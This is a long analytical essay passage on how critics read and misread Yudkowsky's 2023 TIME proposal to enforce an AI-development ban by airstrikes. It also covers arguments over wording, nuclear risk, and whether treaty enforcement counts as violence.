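Most critics who answered Yudkowsky's note of 31 March 2023 granted that he had not proposed nuclear strikes, and most still objected to the policy he had proposed. The accusation that he had proposed nuclear strikes lasted longest among people who did not mention the note.

Some critics may never have seen Yudkowsky's explanation. Someone who read the essay in TIME or heard about it from a friend could easily have missed a note on Twitter. titotal's post about brinkmanship and David Mathers's comment about attacks on nuclear powers both date from 30 March, the day before the note, so they don't show whether either writer later believed Yudkowsky. To reject the explanation, a critic would have to know of it and still maintain that he wanted the allies to use nuclear weapons first. The critics who knew of it instead argued that it hardly mattered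 who used them first.

### First reactions on LessWrong

One LessWrong user copied the notes into a comment, thinking it useful to have Yudkowsky's meaning spelled out. The user accepted Yudkowsky's account of what he had meant but disagreed with him about why people had misread the essay. Yudkowsky blamed others for telling readers what to see in it, but the user thought some LessWrong members had arrived at the nuclear reading on their own, probably after reading quickly.

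One critic concluded in a reply that Yudkowsky had not advocated violence but was "dancing fairly close to the line". The critic's reason was that an AI company reportedly considered Yudkowsky a lunatic, and that if it was one of the major companies, he might have ruined humanity's future. This is a worry about his reputation, since a company could think him a lunatic even if nothing he wrote came close to advocating violence. The critic did not dispute the note or claim that Yudkowsky had wanted nuclear strikes.

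Devin Kalish's 5 April comment on the deleted tweet about survivors also came after the note. Kalish could have accepted the explanation and still made this comment, because Yudkowsky had denied proposing nuclear strikes but had not denied preferring a nuclear war to extinction.

### The exchange under Andrew Critch's post

The accusation came up again on LessWrong two months later. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, posted on 24 May 2023, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2023) asked for more empathy and less vilification of OpenAI. Some commenters discussed when they had begun to lose confidence in Yudkowsky.

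A user called Noosphere described Yudkowsky's TIME essay "and his calls for nuclear strikes on AI centers" as the turning point. Noosphere also thought Yudkowsky was overconfident and worried that he would polarise a subject that had so far stayed out of party politics. Another user replied that Yudkowsky had not called for such strikes and told Noosphere to "please stop lying". This user thought the misreading had been understandable at first, but that Noosphere had no excuse for repeating it after so many discussions.

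Noosphere reread the essay, found airstrikes and acts of war but no nuclear attacks, and edited the comment to withdraw the claim. Noosphere had misremembered the essay, so "lying" was too harsh a word. But the retraction was grudging, as Noosphere only "sort of" retracted and still thought Yudkowsky was "veering dangerously close to hoping for warfare and possible mass deaths" over GPU clusters. Nothing in the note supports the word "hoping", since Yudkowsky had called the policy a horrible last resort.

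A user called iceman raised the more serious objection. Iceman agreed that Yudkowsky had not called for nuclear first strikes, but quoted the airstrike clause and the passage and called the proposal "still entirely deranged and outside international norms". Iceman argued that Yudkowsky was asking people to accept "provoking a nuclear second strike" by attacking a country that had never signed the agreement. Iceman thought it "a weird thing to get hung up on" whether the nuclear weapons were used in the first strike or in the retaliation. Iceman had come to despair of the whole community and described a physical feeling of dread.

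In nuclear strategy, a second strike is retaliation for a nuclear attack. Iceman used the term loosely, because in Yudkowsky's note the allies attack with conventional weapons and the country they bomb would be the first to use nuclear ones. Still, iceman is right that this makes little difference to the victims. In the Russian example, the allies know that nuclear retaliation will follow, so they could prevent it by not bombing the datacenter.

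The distinction does matter, because Noosphere had originally accused Yudkowsky of calling for nuclear strikes, and a person who asks for an airstrike and accepts the danger of retaliation has not done that. It also matters in practice, unless retaliation is certain, because the other side may back down after an airstrike, and then no nuclear weapon is used.

Iceman received two kinds of answer. The conciliatory kind acknowledged that nuclear war was "hella scary" and that nobody had to be comfortable with provoking it. But it held that regulating AI the way countries regulate nuclear weapons was very different from, and far less alarming than, launching a preemptive nuclear strike, and that it was false to call Yudkowsky's proposal totally outside international norms.

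This answer did not address all of iceman's point. Iceman was no longer arguing about a nuclear first strike, and was objecting to an attack on a country outside the agreement. In the note of 31 March, Yudkowsky had himself called threatening such an attack extraordinary. He cited a precedent, so he would not have gone as far as iceman, but he was closer to iceman than to some of his defenders on how unusual the plan was.

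The other answer was to accept the nuclear risk openly. A commenter suggested that iceman did not feel, at least at gut level, that a rogue GPU cluster in a world that had banned such clusters was worse than "a (say) 20% risk of a full nuclear exchange". The commenter then asked iceman to imagine a country building a nuclear weapon that, according to the best physics, would ignite the atmosphere, and asked whether it would still be deranged to risk an ordinary nuclear war to stop the work once everything else had failed.

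The commenter chose the figure of 20 per cent, since Yudkowsky had put no number on "some risk". It shows how much risk a sympathetic reader could take the clause to allow. The commenter did not dispute iceman's reading of Yudkowsky. They disagreed about whether an AI datacenter is anything like a weapon that would burn up the atmosphere, and clearer wording in the passage would not have settled that.

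### Joshua Achiam and the comments of 2024

Some prominent critics objected on grounds that did not depend on nuclear weapons. On 29 March 2023, the day the essay appeared, Joshua Achiam, who by 2024 was OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment, accused Yudkowsky of "calls for extreme violence" and predicted that he would get AI researchers murdered. Achiam's example was the airstrike on a rogue datacenter. He later referred to Yudkowsky as Eliezer "Bomb the Datacenters" Yudkowsky.

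Zvi Mowshowitz collected these posts in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024). Achiam's remarks about the essay do not mention nuclear weapons, so he had nothing to concede in response to the note of 31 March. Yudkowsky had proposed the airstrike and continued to stand by it.

Achiam's other opinions make it unlikely that the note would have won him over. He had put the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years at one in a million. If he is right, then over those ten years, destroying a datacenter could lower the probability of extinction by one in a million at most. Suppose the strike carried only a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear exchange. Extinction would then have to be more than ten thousand times as bad as the exchange for the strike to be worth it. Someone with that estimate has little reason to care which side fires first. (Achiam gave a looser figure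 for the next hundred years, "much less than 100%", which would leave more room for a strike.)

Mowshowitz defended Yudkowsky, but his summary was milder than the original. He described Yudkowsky as saying that the members of an international agreement forbidding AGI development would enforce it by physical force once they ran out of alternatives. He added that every law and treaty works this way. His summary omits that the force might be used against a country that had never joined, and that Yudkowsky would accept a risk of nuclear exchange.

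In the comments on *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, one user cited iceman's 2023 objection and agreed with most of it. The user granted that Yudkowsky hadn't explicitly called for violence, but added that "treaties are not usually enforced with nuclear war, for obvious reasons". A second user replied that Yudkowsky "did not call for enforcement via nuclear war", and quoted both the passage and the note.

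The correction was fair. Enforcing a treaty "with nuclear war" would mean using nuclear war to enforce it, whereas Yudkowsky's plan uses a conventional airstrike, and the other country might start a nuclear war in response. But the phrase appeared about a year and a half after he had explained himself, on a site where users had been discussing the explanation since the beginning. One loose phrase in one comment is slight evidence, though it suggests that even regular readers did not always have the distinction in mind.

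One commenter then argued that using force on outsiders over very important principles is entirely normal, and gave the ban on piracy as the main example. The commenter said a person could call the same approach "deranged" for AI only if they believed that a rogue superintelligence in North Korea could not hurt anyone in the United States.

Another critic agreed with the principle but knew of no case in which countries had enforced it on a non-signatory with nuclear weapons. This critic thought such a case would involve greater risk and cost, but no change in norms. They compared the datacenter to a laboratory working on a virus that could kill everyone, with no serious precautions against a leak.

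An opponent replied that the taboo on escalating to nuclear war was far stronger than most other international norms, and that this was why states fought through proxies and covert operations. The answer was that the norm forbids the nuclear response but not the conventional strike before it. Iran had recently launched many missiles at Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The same person believed that the United States had never directly struck a nuclear power on its own territory.

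By this stage the commenters were treating the strike as conventional and the nuclear weapons as the other side's response, as Yudkowsky had explained. They still disagreed about whether anyone should carry out such a strike.

### "Willing to cause nuclear war"

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum later discussed an animated film of Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, in which people in a simulation outwit the slower beings who run it. One user thought the story was a bad analogy for the danger of AI. Another said it would be reasonable as a fanciful tale, but sounded "more sinister" when Yudkowsky seemed to believe events would unfold roughly like this, and when he implied elsewhere that "we should be willing to cause nuclear war to enforce his priorities".

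This is different from accusing Yudkowsky of calling for nuclear strikes. A country can help cause a nuclear war without using a nuclear weapon, and the comment does not specify who would launch one.

The reply concerned who would be responsible for a nuclear war. Suppose one country does something that another sincerely considers more threatening than nuclear war, and refuses any compromise that would make it safe. The threatened country destroys the infrastructure used for that work, and the first country responds with nuclear weapons. The person replying argued that it would then be inaccurate to say the threatened country had caused the war.

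The exception was bad faith, and the war would be the threatened country's own fault if it knew the activity was harmless, had turned down a safer alternative and was really after power. But the person replying had never seen anyone argue competently that Yudkowsky had such motives. Some tweets had implied that he was raising money for MIRI, but the person doubted that, even if he were, he would think its funding worth a nuclear war.

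The reply answers "sinister" well but "cause" only partly. Two parties can both cause a war even if one of them deserves all the blame. In the Russian example, the allies could prevent the retaliation by holding back, so in that sense Yudkowsky is willing to have them help cause it. Where retaliation is possible but not certain, "willing to risk nuclear war" is a better description. After reading the text, the person replying granted that this view of responsibility "wouldn't be obvious to everyone".

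### Yann LeCun's disagreement

Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023, soon after the essay appeared. Mowshowitz (2023) reproduced the exchange in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, and readers added more of LeCun's remarks in the comments. In those remarks, he called it "preposterous" to suppose that intelligent systems would inevitably want to dominate or destroy humanity, since engineers would have to design them to do so. He considered a very sudden leap to superhuman ability "utterly impossible". He wrote that people were "discussing the sex of angels" until somebody had a half-credible design for such a system, and that at worst, engineers would find no way to make it safe and would not deploy it.

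If LeCun is right, no government will ever have to choose between allowing a dangerous training run and risking nuclear war. His view puts him firmly against the policy but doesn't address what Yudkowsky meant by the passage, so he belongs neither with the critics who accepted the explanation nor with those who repeated the accusation.

### The wording in print

Vice's 2023 report and Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) present nuclear war or nuclear threats as something that Yudkowsky or people like him wanted. Vivek Haldar's undated video script, *AI doomers will doom us*, presents nuclear war as a risk of the airstrike. So do two reviews of a book Yudkowsky published in 2025, one of them in the libertarian magazine Reason.

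| Publication | Subject | Wording on nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Vice | 2023 essay | "threaten to nuke countries"; "Nuclear War Preferable" |
| Andreessen | People who fear AI | "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war" |
| Haldar | Yudkowsky's proposal | Airstrikes "even at the risk" of a nuclear exchange |
| Reason | 2025 book | "conventional airstrikes", "even risking nuclear war" |
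| Another review | 2025 book | Bombing data centres "even if this risks nuclear war" |

Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in a June 2023 essay that AI would make almost everything people care about better. He did not mention Yudkowsky's note, which had come out more than two months earlier. He described "true believers" who wanted extreme restrictions on AI, from a ban on its development "all the way up to" the items in the table. That sentence did not name Yudkowsky, but it linked to the TIME essay and to a blog post about "lunatics" who were "willing to risk a global nuclear war". Andreessen left out the blog post's word "risk", and so presented nuclear war as one of the restrictions the believers were demanding.

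Andreessen's next sentence, that the believers' precautionary stance "may require large amounts of physical violence and death", is more defensible. It is true of Yudkowsky's policy if a nuclear-armed country defies it and retaliates. But Andreessen attributed the stance to a whole class of people. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, objected that Yudkowsky was "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and that Andreessen was treating Yudkowsky's extreme views as characteristic of the rest. Jacobs did not comment on the wording about nuclear war, which doesn't show that he agreed with it.

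Haldar correctly described the nuclear exchange as a possible result of the airstrike. He still thought the idea was "batshit crazy" and that podcast hosts should have challenged Yudkowsky on it. He then added an exaggeration his objection didn't need, accusing Yudkowsky of being willing to doom humanity "for real" to prevent a theoretical doom later. The accusation treats a risk of nuclear war as a certainty and nuclear war as the end of humanity, although Yudkowsky expects a nuclear war to leave survivors.

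The reviews from 2025 and after concern a different text, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and which came out on 16 September 2025. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* gives Soares about half the credit for turning Yudkowsky's "polarizing style and extraordinary verbosity" into something a general audience could read. But the book was not meant to sound moderate. According to *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI believed that the public was tired of cautious messages and might respond to a clear and unambivalent one.

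In the lines that Reason quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international coalition to destroy rogue datacenters by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". The word "conventional" was not in the 2023 essay. They also justify accepting the nuclear risk of such an attack by saying that datacenters "can kill more people than nuclear weapons". This is close to the old priority clause, but it compares how many people the two dangers could kill and no longer ranks preventing the danger from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

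Neither reviewer was sympathetic. Reason's reviewer followed the proposal with the book's assurance that such measures would make little difference to most people's daily lives or to the power of the state. The other reviewer focused on a rule against owning more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. This reviewer called the argument a form of Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward or loss should decide what a person does. The same reviewer thought the whole scenario a fantasy and wanted superintelligent AI left to science fiction, but still described the policy as accepting a risk of nuclear war.

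The note of 31 March may not have changed their minds. They were reviewing a book with clearer wording, and may never have read the note or held the earlier view. The improvement may be due more to the word "conventional" than to anything Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter.

A December 2025 copy of Vice's report, from more than two and a half years after the essay, still had "Nuclear War Preferable" in its original headline and the claim about threatening to nuke countries in its second paragraph. Vice probably wrote the report before it could have seen the note, but it had plenty of time afterward to change those lines.

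## Whether the misreading was avoidable

Yudkowsky wrote in his note of 31 March that his meaning was "immediately obvious to any reader who hasn't seen it before", and blamed other people for the misreading. But a writer may be able to predict even a careless misreading, and several readers who accepted his account of what he meant still thought he should have foreseen this one.

### Decoupling and contextualizing norms

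The fullest statement of this criticism starts from *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo posted on LessWrong within days of the essay. Ngo does not mention Yudkowsky in the post, but commenters applied it to the passage and he joined in.

Ngo takes two terms from Chris Leong. Under decoupling norms, a speaker can ask others to judge a claim apart from its possible implications, and people who keep raising those implications look sloppy or evasive. Under contextualizing norms, listeners expect the speaker to address the implications, and a speaker who leaves them out looks sloppy or evasive. Ngo says that LessWrong has very strong decoupling norms, as does the branch of moral philosophy concerned with which outcomes are better than others.

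In policy debate, by contrast, someone who says that outcome X is worse than outcome Y may seem to support causing Y to avoid X. Ngo thinks this habit has both bad and good causes. People in politics avoid decoupled statements partly because opponents can easily attack them. But decoupling also makes some dirty tricks easier. A speaker can build a stereotype out of statements that are each literally true, or steer a debate with loaded hypotheticals and then claim to be just asking questions. An audience that has seen these tricks has some reason to question a speaker's motives for ranking two catastrophes.

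The priority clause is such a ranking, and Yudkowsky published it for a general audience in TIME, whose print readership the forum member lilly put at 1.6 million. Ngo's account fits the risk clause less well. Yudkowsky introduced both clauses with an instruction to governments, so even the strictest decoupling reader would find a policy proposal in the passage, though not a proposal for a nuclear strike.

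### Why someone might prefer a war and still refuse to start it

Ngo gives five reasons why a person could think a war the lesser evil and still not endorse starting it:

- **A moral rule.** The person may hold that starting wars is wrong whatever the expected results.
- **Precedent.** Endorsing one war may make others more likely, including wars the person opposes.
- **Trust.** Other people may have given someone the power to start a war only because they trusted that person not to. Voters would hardly give the launch codes to a president who planned to use them whenever the sums came out right.
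- **Disagreement about the facts.** If many people doubt that X really is worse than Y, starting the war alone may be what Ngo calls defecting in an epistemic prisoner's dilemma. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. In the epistemic version, the two sides want the same result and disagree about what will bring it about. Each does best by its own estimate if it acts alone, yet if both do so, the outcome is worse by both estimates.
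- **Disagreement about values.** A moral prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, except that the sides care about different things.

Yudkowsky mentioned a limit of this kind in his note, when he endorsed the taboo on first use. The essay sets no such limit on nuclear weapons, so a reader with contextualizing habits found nothing in it to qualify the ranking. The fourth reason also counts against the airstrike itself, because a country that builds a datacenter in defiance of the allies presumably doubts that the datacenter is dangerous, and the allies would be bombing it over a disputed claim.

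Ngo does not want people to stop making such comparisons. He thinks a speaker can make most of them safely with enough care, and that someone who finds the effort too great is not being dishonest by keeping quiet. He points out that LessWrong users have to make a similar effort when they want to accuse somebody of arguing in bad faith.

### The argument over the sentence

One commenter under *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* denied that contextualizing was a norm. The commenter thought most people cannot reliably keep two claims and the relation between them in mind, so when they hear "X would imply Y", they remember X and Y as separate assertions. Readers are supposed to fit Yudkowsky's complicated sentence into what they already know about how deterrence and red lines work. Readers without that knowledge have to hold the whole sentence in mind at once. Not everyone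 can, so some replace it with a simpler sentence, in this case "something crazy that was not actually said".

The commenter granted that a short explanation of international relations would have improved the essay. But they argued that making a habit of such simplification would be catastrophic, because alignment is still unsolved and people cannot work on it without discussing complicated things.

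Ngo replied that clarifying the sentence did not require a lecture, because there were easy ways to improve it. He singled out "run some risk" as a phrase that could mean many different things. He also claimed that most smart people who spent a full five minutes thinking about where a misreading would do the most harm would have picked out the sentences about nuclear exchange. He acknowledged that communication is hard and that nobody sees the misunderstandings a writer has prevented, but he still called this one "avoidable if actually trying". He said people could do the difficult thinking about alignment in places where others read closely, and give the wider public a much simpler version.

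Yudkowsky could reasonably have spent five minutes on the sentence, even though TIME had given him only a day to write the essay. The sentence was also easy to find, because it is the only one in the essay that mentions nuclear weapons.

Another commenter objected to treating the deterrence reading as the decoupled one. Yudkowsky mentions neither deterrence nor red lines in the passage, so a reader who finds them there is adding context, just like a reader who finds a suggestion to start a nuclear war. A strictly decoupled reader would see only some unspecified risk. The objection seems mostly right, though the deterrence reading has more support in the text, because "Make it explicit in international diplomacy" suggests a warning to other countries. But both readers are adding something Yudkowsky left out, and he could not count on TIME's readers to know enough about nuclear strategy to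 add deterrence themselves.

A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the TIME essay agreed that Yudkowsky had not endorsed dropping nuclear weapons on datacenters, but found it "not surprising at all" that people thought he had. It bothered the critic that Yudkowsky considered the issue important enough to risk nuclear war, but apparently not important enough to respect common sensibilities when discussing one. Many of the politicians Yudkowsky needed to persuade come from cultures much less direct than the American one. The critic recalled a scene from a book by Sten Nadolny in which a passenger has to convince a flight attendant as fast as possible that the pilot is about to make a fatal mistake, and realises that this means speaking slowly enough not to seem hysterical.

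### The passage rewritten

Ngo did not offer a replacement for the sentence. With the missing details added, it might read:

> Governments should say openly that they want to prevent extinction by AI even more than they want to prevent a full nuclear war. If a country outside the agreement builds a datacenter for forbidden training runs and diplomacy fails, the allies should be willing to destroy the building with conventional weapons, even if that country threatens nuclear retaliation. The allies should never use nuclear weapons first.

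This is 17 words longer than the original. A smaller, two-word repair would add "conventional" before "airstrike" and change "nuclear exchange" to "nuclear retaliation" in the risk clause. Within two days, Yudkowsky used the second phrase himself in a note about the risk of "nuclear retaliation from a nuclear non-signatory country", which makes clear who would use nuclear weapons first.

The longer version would block some of the hostile readings and leave others standing.

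| Reading | Does the rewrite block it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The allies should use or threaten nuclear strikes | Yes | It names conventional weapons and rules out first use |
| The allies should attack any country that refuses to sign | Yes | Only a forbidden datacenter leads to an attack |
| "Some risk" means a small risk | Partly | It mentions a nuclear threat but gives no probability |
| Nuclear war is preferable to advanced AI | No | The ranking is still there, in plainer words |
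| The policy would end in nuclear war | No | This is a forecast about what countries would do |

Yudkowsky spent most of his note denying the first of these. If the essay had included a sentence forbidding first use, a journalist who quoted it could hardly have written, as Vice did, that he wanted to "threaten to nuke countries". That sentence would not have prevented Vice's headline about preferring nuclear war, because the headline rests on the ranking. Yudkowsky could have cut the ranking, but then the essay would not have explained why he accepted such a danger.

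Some of the hostility had little to do with wording. One commenter under *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* suspected that many critics simply disagreed with Yudkowsky about how far to go to slow down AI. Another thought that people often lose track of an "if" because they refuse to imagine the condition being true.

Yudkowsky could also have left the sentence out. A LessWrong writer who shared most of his worries about AI would have dropped the two most quoted sentences and kept the proposed ban, even though this would have made the essay less stark, but was not sure that Yudkowsky had chosen badly. The essay came up at a White House press briefing, and it is hard to know which of its bold statements drew the attention and which only gave opponents something to quote. The rewrite avoids most of this dilemma. It still proposes bombing a nuclear power if necessary, and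 would probably have produced alarming but more accurate headlines.

Clearer wording would also have suited Yudkowsky's own demand that governments spell out what would make them use force. He was advising diplomats rather than drafting their announcement, so he did not have to be as explicit as they would. Still, it is odd that he left out who would fire first in a sentence that called for being explicit.

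### What unprimed readers saw

Yudkowsky's defence depends on how people read the passage before anyone explains it to them. Two hostile readers came close to his meaning the day before he explained it. David Mathers did so in his comment on the TIME essay, but he marked his reading as an assumption. The forum member who called the plan brinkmanship decided that only a threat to bomb datacentres in nuclear-armed countries would make sense, but promised to edit the post if Yudkowsky had meant something else. Neither would have needed to hedge if the meaning had been immediately obvious.

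One LessWrong user's impression that some members had reached the nuclear reading unaided is weak evidence against Yudkowsky. The user was guessing at how other people had read the essay, and few of them can be assumed to have read it before seeing someone else's interpretation. Within hours of publication, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum had posted links to 19 critical tweets about the essay.

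But LessWrong members were about as well prepared to read Yudkowsky as any audience. They were used to decoupling, and many knew his earlier work. If even some of them misread the passage, whether or not a tweet had influenced them, he could expect worse from the general public. Ngo's criticism requires only that the misreading was foreseeable, so it holds even if all of those readers were careless.

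lilly's four friends, whose summarised reactions include nothing about nuclear war, are the closest thing to a test. lilly wanted to know whether the essay would alienate people, though, and did not report asking what the sentence meant. lilly invited other forum members to collect reactions as well, since "we can do better than just speculate".

No formal survey or experiment on how readers take the passage has come to light, though one may exist. Researchers could easily run an experiment by finding people who had never heard of the essay, showing half of them the original paragraph and half the rewritten one, and asking everybody which weapons the allies would use and who would use nuclear weapons first. If Yudkowsky is right, few people in either group should get this wrong. If Ngo is right, the rewrite should produce clearly fewer mistakes. Without such a test, the best argument for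 Ngo's view is that the rewrite would have taken little effort. It could hardly have made the nuclear-strike reading more common, and it would have given Yudkowsky a much better answer to anyone who repeated that reading.

### Framing the essay for national-security readers

LessWrong users returned to the essay in 2025, in the comments on a paper about deterrence. One of them, who described himself as deep inside the Washington policy world, said he could not understand why people in AI policy treated any mention of military force as a gaffe. National-security officials had already said publicly that force was an acceptable response to some cyberattacks. People in that world, he wrote, would consider it a gaffe to call AI a major threat to national security and then rule out ever using the military against it.

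A second user replied that people had seen others mock Yudkowsky and expected to be mocked too. Some people had tried to convince this user that Yudkowsky's mention of military escalation was one of the worst things anyone had ever done for AI policy, and they kept citing mocking Twitter threads as proof.

The Washington commenter's surprise somewhat supports the view that readers who understand red lines would not be troubled by the essay. Ngo suggested something similar in 2023, when he wrote that discussions of international policy are in some ways more decoupled than discussions of domestic policy. But the Washington commenter was discussing military force in general, and did not say how his colleagues would read the sentence on a nuclear exchange.

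A third user thought Yudkowsky could predictably have done better if he had been writing for national-security readers rather than aiming for brutal honesty or a cry from the heart. Such readers think in terms of an escalation ladder, the increasingly severe steps a government can take before it resorts to war. Yudkowsky goes from tracking chips to an airstrike with nothing in between. Daniel Eth had supplied some of the missing steps in the comments on the TIME essay in 2023. Diplomacy would come first, then probably economic sanctions, and military force only if those failed. If Yudkowsky had listed these steps, readers could have seen nuclear retaliation as the last danger in a long sequence.

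The third user also wanted to know how countries would reach an agreement, how they would track the chips, what benefits of AI the world would give up, and how confident anyone could be of catching a violator. Yudkowsky had called for tracking but had not explained how it would work. The user added that most people in government have neither the time nor the inclination to assess an argument from first principles, and need concrete evidence or expert opinion. The user would have concentrated on tests that could show the danger, then used the resulting agreement among technical experts to change policy.

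This is advice for a longer article with a different audience, and it goes well beyond Ngo's complaint about a vague phrase. The third user did not regret the essay either. This user and others had feared at the time it would make everyone in AI safety look bad. By 2025, so many different people were worried about AI that any of them could say they disagreed with Yudkowsky and explain their own view.

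## Whether enforcing a treaty by arms is violence

Even with perfect wording, the essay would still have proposed an airstrike, and some critics consider a proposal to bomb a building a call for violence no matter who uses nuclear weapons afterwards. Some who make this charge mean that Yudkowsky wants states to use violence, while others mean that he encourages individuals to use it. Joshua Achiam made the second charge when he predicted that Yudkowsky would get AI researchers murdered.

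### The note of 30 March 2023

Yudkowsky answered the charge about states the day after TIME published the essay. He did not deny that enforcing his treaty might kill people. He wrote that people who defy a law go to jail, and that if they try to escape, somebody shoots them. He said an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or "a shooting war that kills people outright".

Yudkowsky credited two writers with teaching him to speak openly about the use of force. George Orwell thought totalitarian governments won public support for brutal policies by describing mass graves in vague euphemisms that hid the deaths. Robert Heinlein, the science-fiction writer, thought unarmed citizens had no right to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who carried guns to defend them.

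Yudkowsky thinks Heinlein and Orwell would disagree about threats that nobody has to carry out. He supposes Orwell would count the actual bodies, and would care that very few people go to jail in a working tax system. Yudkowsky sides more with Heinlein, and sees little moral difference between threatening force and using it. If he is right, he can't excuse the airstrike by saying the threat alone would probably be enough.

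Yudkowsky then asked whether a treaty that needs guns and airstrikes is "violence". He answered that lawful force differs from unlawful force, and that people usually mean the unlawful kind when they talk about violence. Somebody who says "I do not endorse the use of violence" does not mean that nobody may punch a mugger, or that governments should abolish taxes. Yudkowsky opposes the local rules that stop people from building housing, but he doesn't endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them. A shooter who complained that the councillor had been violent would be misusing the word.

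Yudkowsky did not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong. He wrote that one can make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery. He also invited critics to argue that the treaty was not worth the force it would require, and said he had been frank about that force to help them do so. He was angry that people, especially self-described libertarians, quoted his frank statements as a call for violence.

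*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published three years later, explains the distinction more carefully. He argued that the force of a well-run state is predictable and avoidable, and comes from a short list of licensed sources whose rules almost anyone can learn. People know that if they pay their taxes, nobody will shoot them. Such force can still be terribly unjust, as when a peasant has to hand over two thirds of the harvest. He now called lawful and unlawful force "two different shapes of violence", which accepts his critics' broader use of the word, though he still thought most people reserve it for force they can't predict or avoid.

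### The dispute over the word

One LessWrong commenter could not understand why some people stop recognising violence when an authority commits it legally. A police officer who shoots somebody dead may act lawfully and even morally, but the person is still dead. If lawful force by an authority were not violence, the commenter argued, the American bombing of Vietnam would count as non-violent. The commenter also mentioned Breonna Taylor, whom police in Kentucky shot dead in her own home, and who did not know who was shooting or why. Her case is also a problem for Yudkowsky's later definition, since she could neither predict the force nor avoid it. He had limited his claim to well-run states, so it does not cover people who live in badly run ones.

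The commenter, who is German, thought that confusing what is legal with what is moral had led to horrors. They would not bomb a datacenter even with their government's approval, and so would not ask the government to do it for them. Yet they were "highly sympathetic to Eliezer not mincing words". They wrote that anyone who wants such a treaty to work supports violent enforcement if diplomacy fails.

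Others defended the narrower use of "violence". In a later argument about Yudkowsky, a former prosecutor recalled requesting several thousand arrest warrants over 15 years. The prosecutor was sure that some of those people had resisted arrest, but would never have described requesting a warrant as calling for violence. An opponent found this evasive, arguing that Yudkowsky had plainly asked for violence and merely had preferences about its form. Richard Ngo, who criticised the passage's wording, agreed that people should not conflate lawful and unlawful force.

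Most of this dispute is about how broadly to define "violence." If it means any force that injures or kills, Yudkowsky proposed violence under certain conditions, and so does everyone who wants an armed police force. If it means unlawful force, the charge is much more serious, but a critic then has to show that the airstrike would be unlawful. It is unfair to show only that he proposed force that could kill and let readers conclude that he proposed unlawful force.

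Ordinary usage supports Yudkowsky less than he thinks. His examples are muggers, taxes and planning rules, but an airstrike on another country is much closer to war, which people commonly call violent. A defender who insists that such a strike isn't violence also risks the kind of euphemism Orwell warned about. Yudkowsky mostly avoids this, because he says in the same note that the treaty may kill people.

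### A country that never agreed

Whether the strike would be lawful is a substantive question, not just a dispute over the word "violence". Yudkowsky's comparison with domestic law fits a country that joins the treaty and then breaks it better than it fits a non-signatory, since most treaties, as he conceded, bind only their signatories.

Current law is mostly against Yudkowsky. The United Nations Charter forbids states to attack one another except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. His own precedent, Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor, is a poor one because the Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The allies could ask the Council to authorise a strike on North Korea, but they could not get authorisation for one on Russia, which has a veto.

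They could instead claim self-defence. Yudkowsky gives the basis for this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which sorts dangerous products by whom they can kill. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave it to them and the company. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he considers it a matter for treaties. If he is right about the danger, a country can hardly call its datacenter an internal affair.

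But no court has the authority to decide for both sides whether he is right, and the catastrophe has not happened yet. One commenter on the 2026 essay was reminded of *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, and wondered how far anyone may legitimately go to prevent something that is only a possibility.

Yudkowsky's later test, whether people can predict the force and avoid it, gives a friendlier answer, but too many things pass it.

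| Use of force | Predictable and avoidable? | Authority over the target |
|---|---|---|
| Jailing somebody who evades tax | Yes | The law of the country |
| Bombing a treaty member's secret datacenter | Yes, after a warning | The treaty it signed |
| Bombing a non-signatory's datacenter | Yes, after a warning | None that it has accepted |
| A gang burning shops that refuse to pay it | Yes, if the gang keeps its word | None |
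| A firebomb at an executive's house | No | None |

A shopkeeper can stay safe by paying a gang every week, but that doesn't make the gang's force lawful. Yudkowsky also requires the force to come from licensed sources, but nobody has licensed an alliance to make rules for outsiders. The allies differ from the gang because they would impose the same ban on themselves, with no exception for their own governments or militaries, and would be trying to save the other country's people as well as their own.

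Those are reasons to think the strike might be right, but they don't make it lawful. A strike on a non-signatory would probably be unlawful under existing law. If so, it is "violence" even in the sense Yudkowsky recommended in 2023. He could still defend it the way he says one can defend John Brown.

### "Bombing datacenters" as a quotation

Yudkowsky objects that critics put "bombing datacenters" in quotation marks, although he never used those two words. He calls the quotation fabricated and the people who repeat it liars. He thought that the airstrike clause, even out of context, described states protecting an already working ban, not "some guy with a truck bomb" attacking one datacenter in his own country while all the others keep running. When he complained, critics replied that he had pretty much said it. He answered that the difference must matter if they thought it worth lying about.

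The phrase accurately describes the physical act, because an airstrike on a building is a bombing. But it is a false quotation, and as a summary it leaves out who does the bombing and when, which makes it easy to turn a proposal about states into advice for individuals. Some people who shorten the phrase are probably just summarising, so calling them all liars is too harsh.

Yudkowsky has a weaker case when he says the same about "nuking datacenters". Before the TIME essay, he had described a treaty on a podcast under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a GPU cluster, as a commenter on the 2026 essay pointed out. Yudkowsky later said he had forgotten this, and that he had been picturing a world that survived, not recommending a policy. He recanted and apologised for the phrasing.

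### The attack on Sam Altman's house

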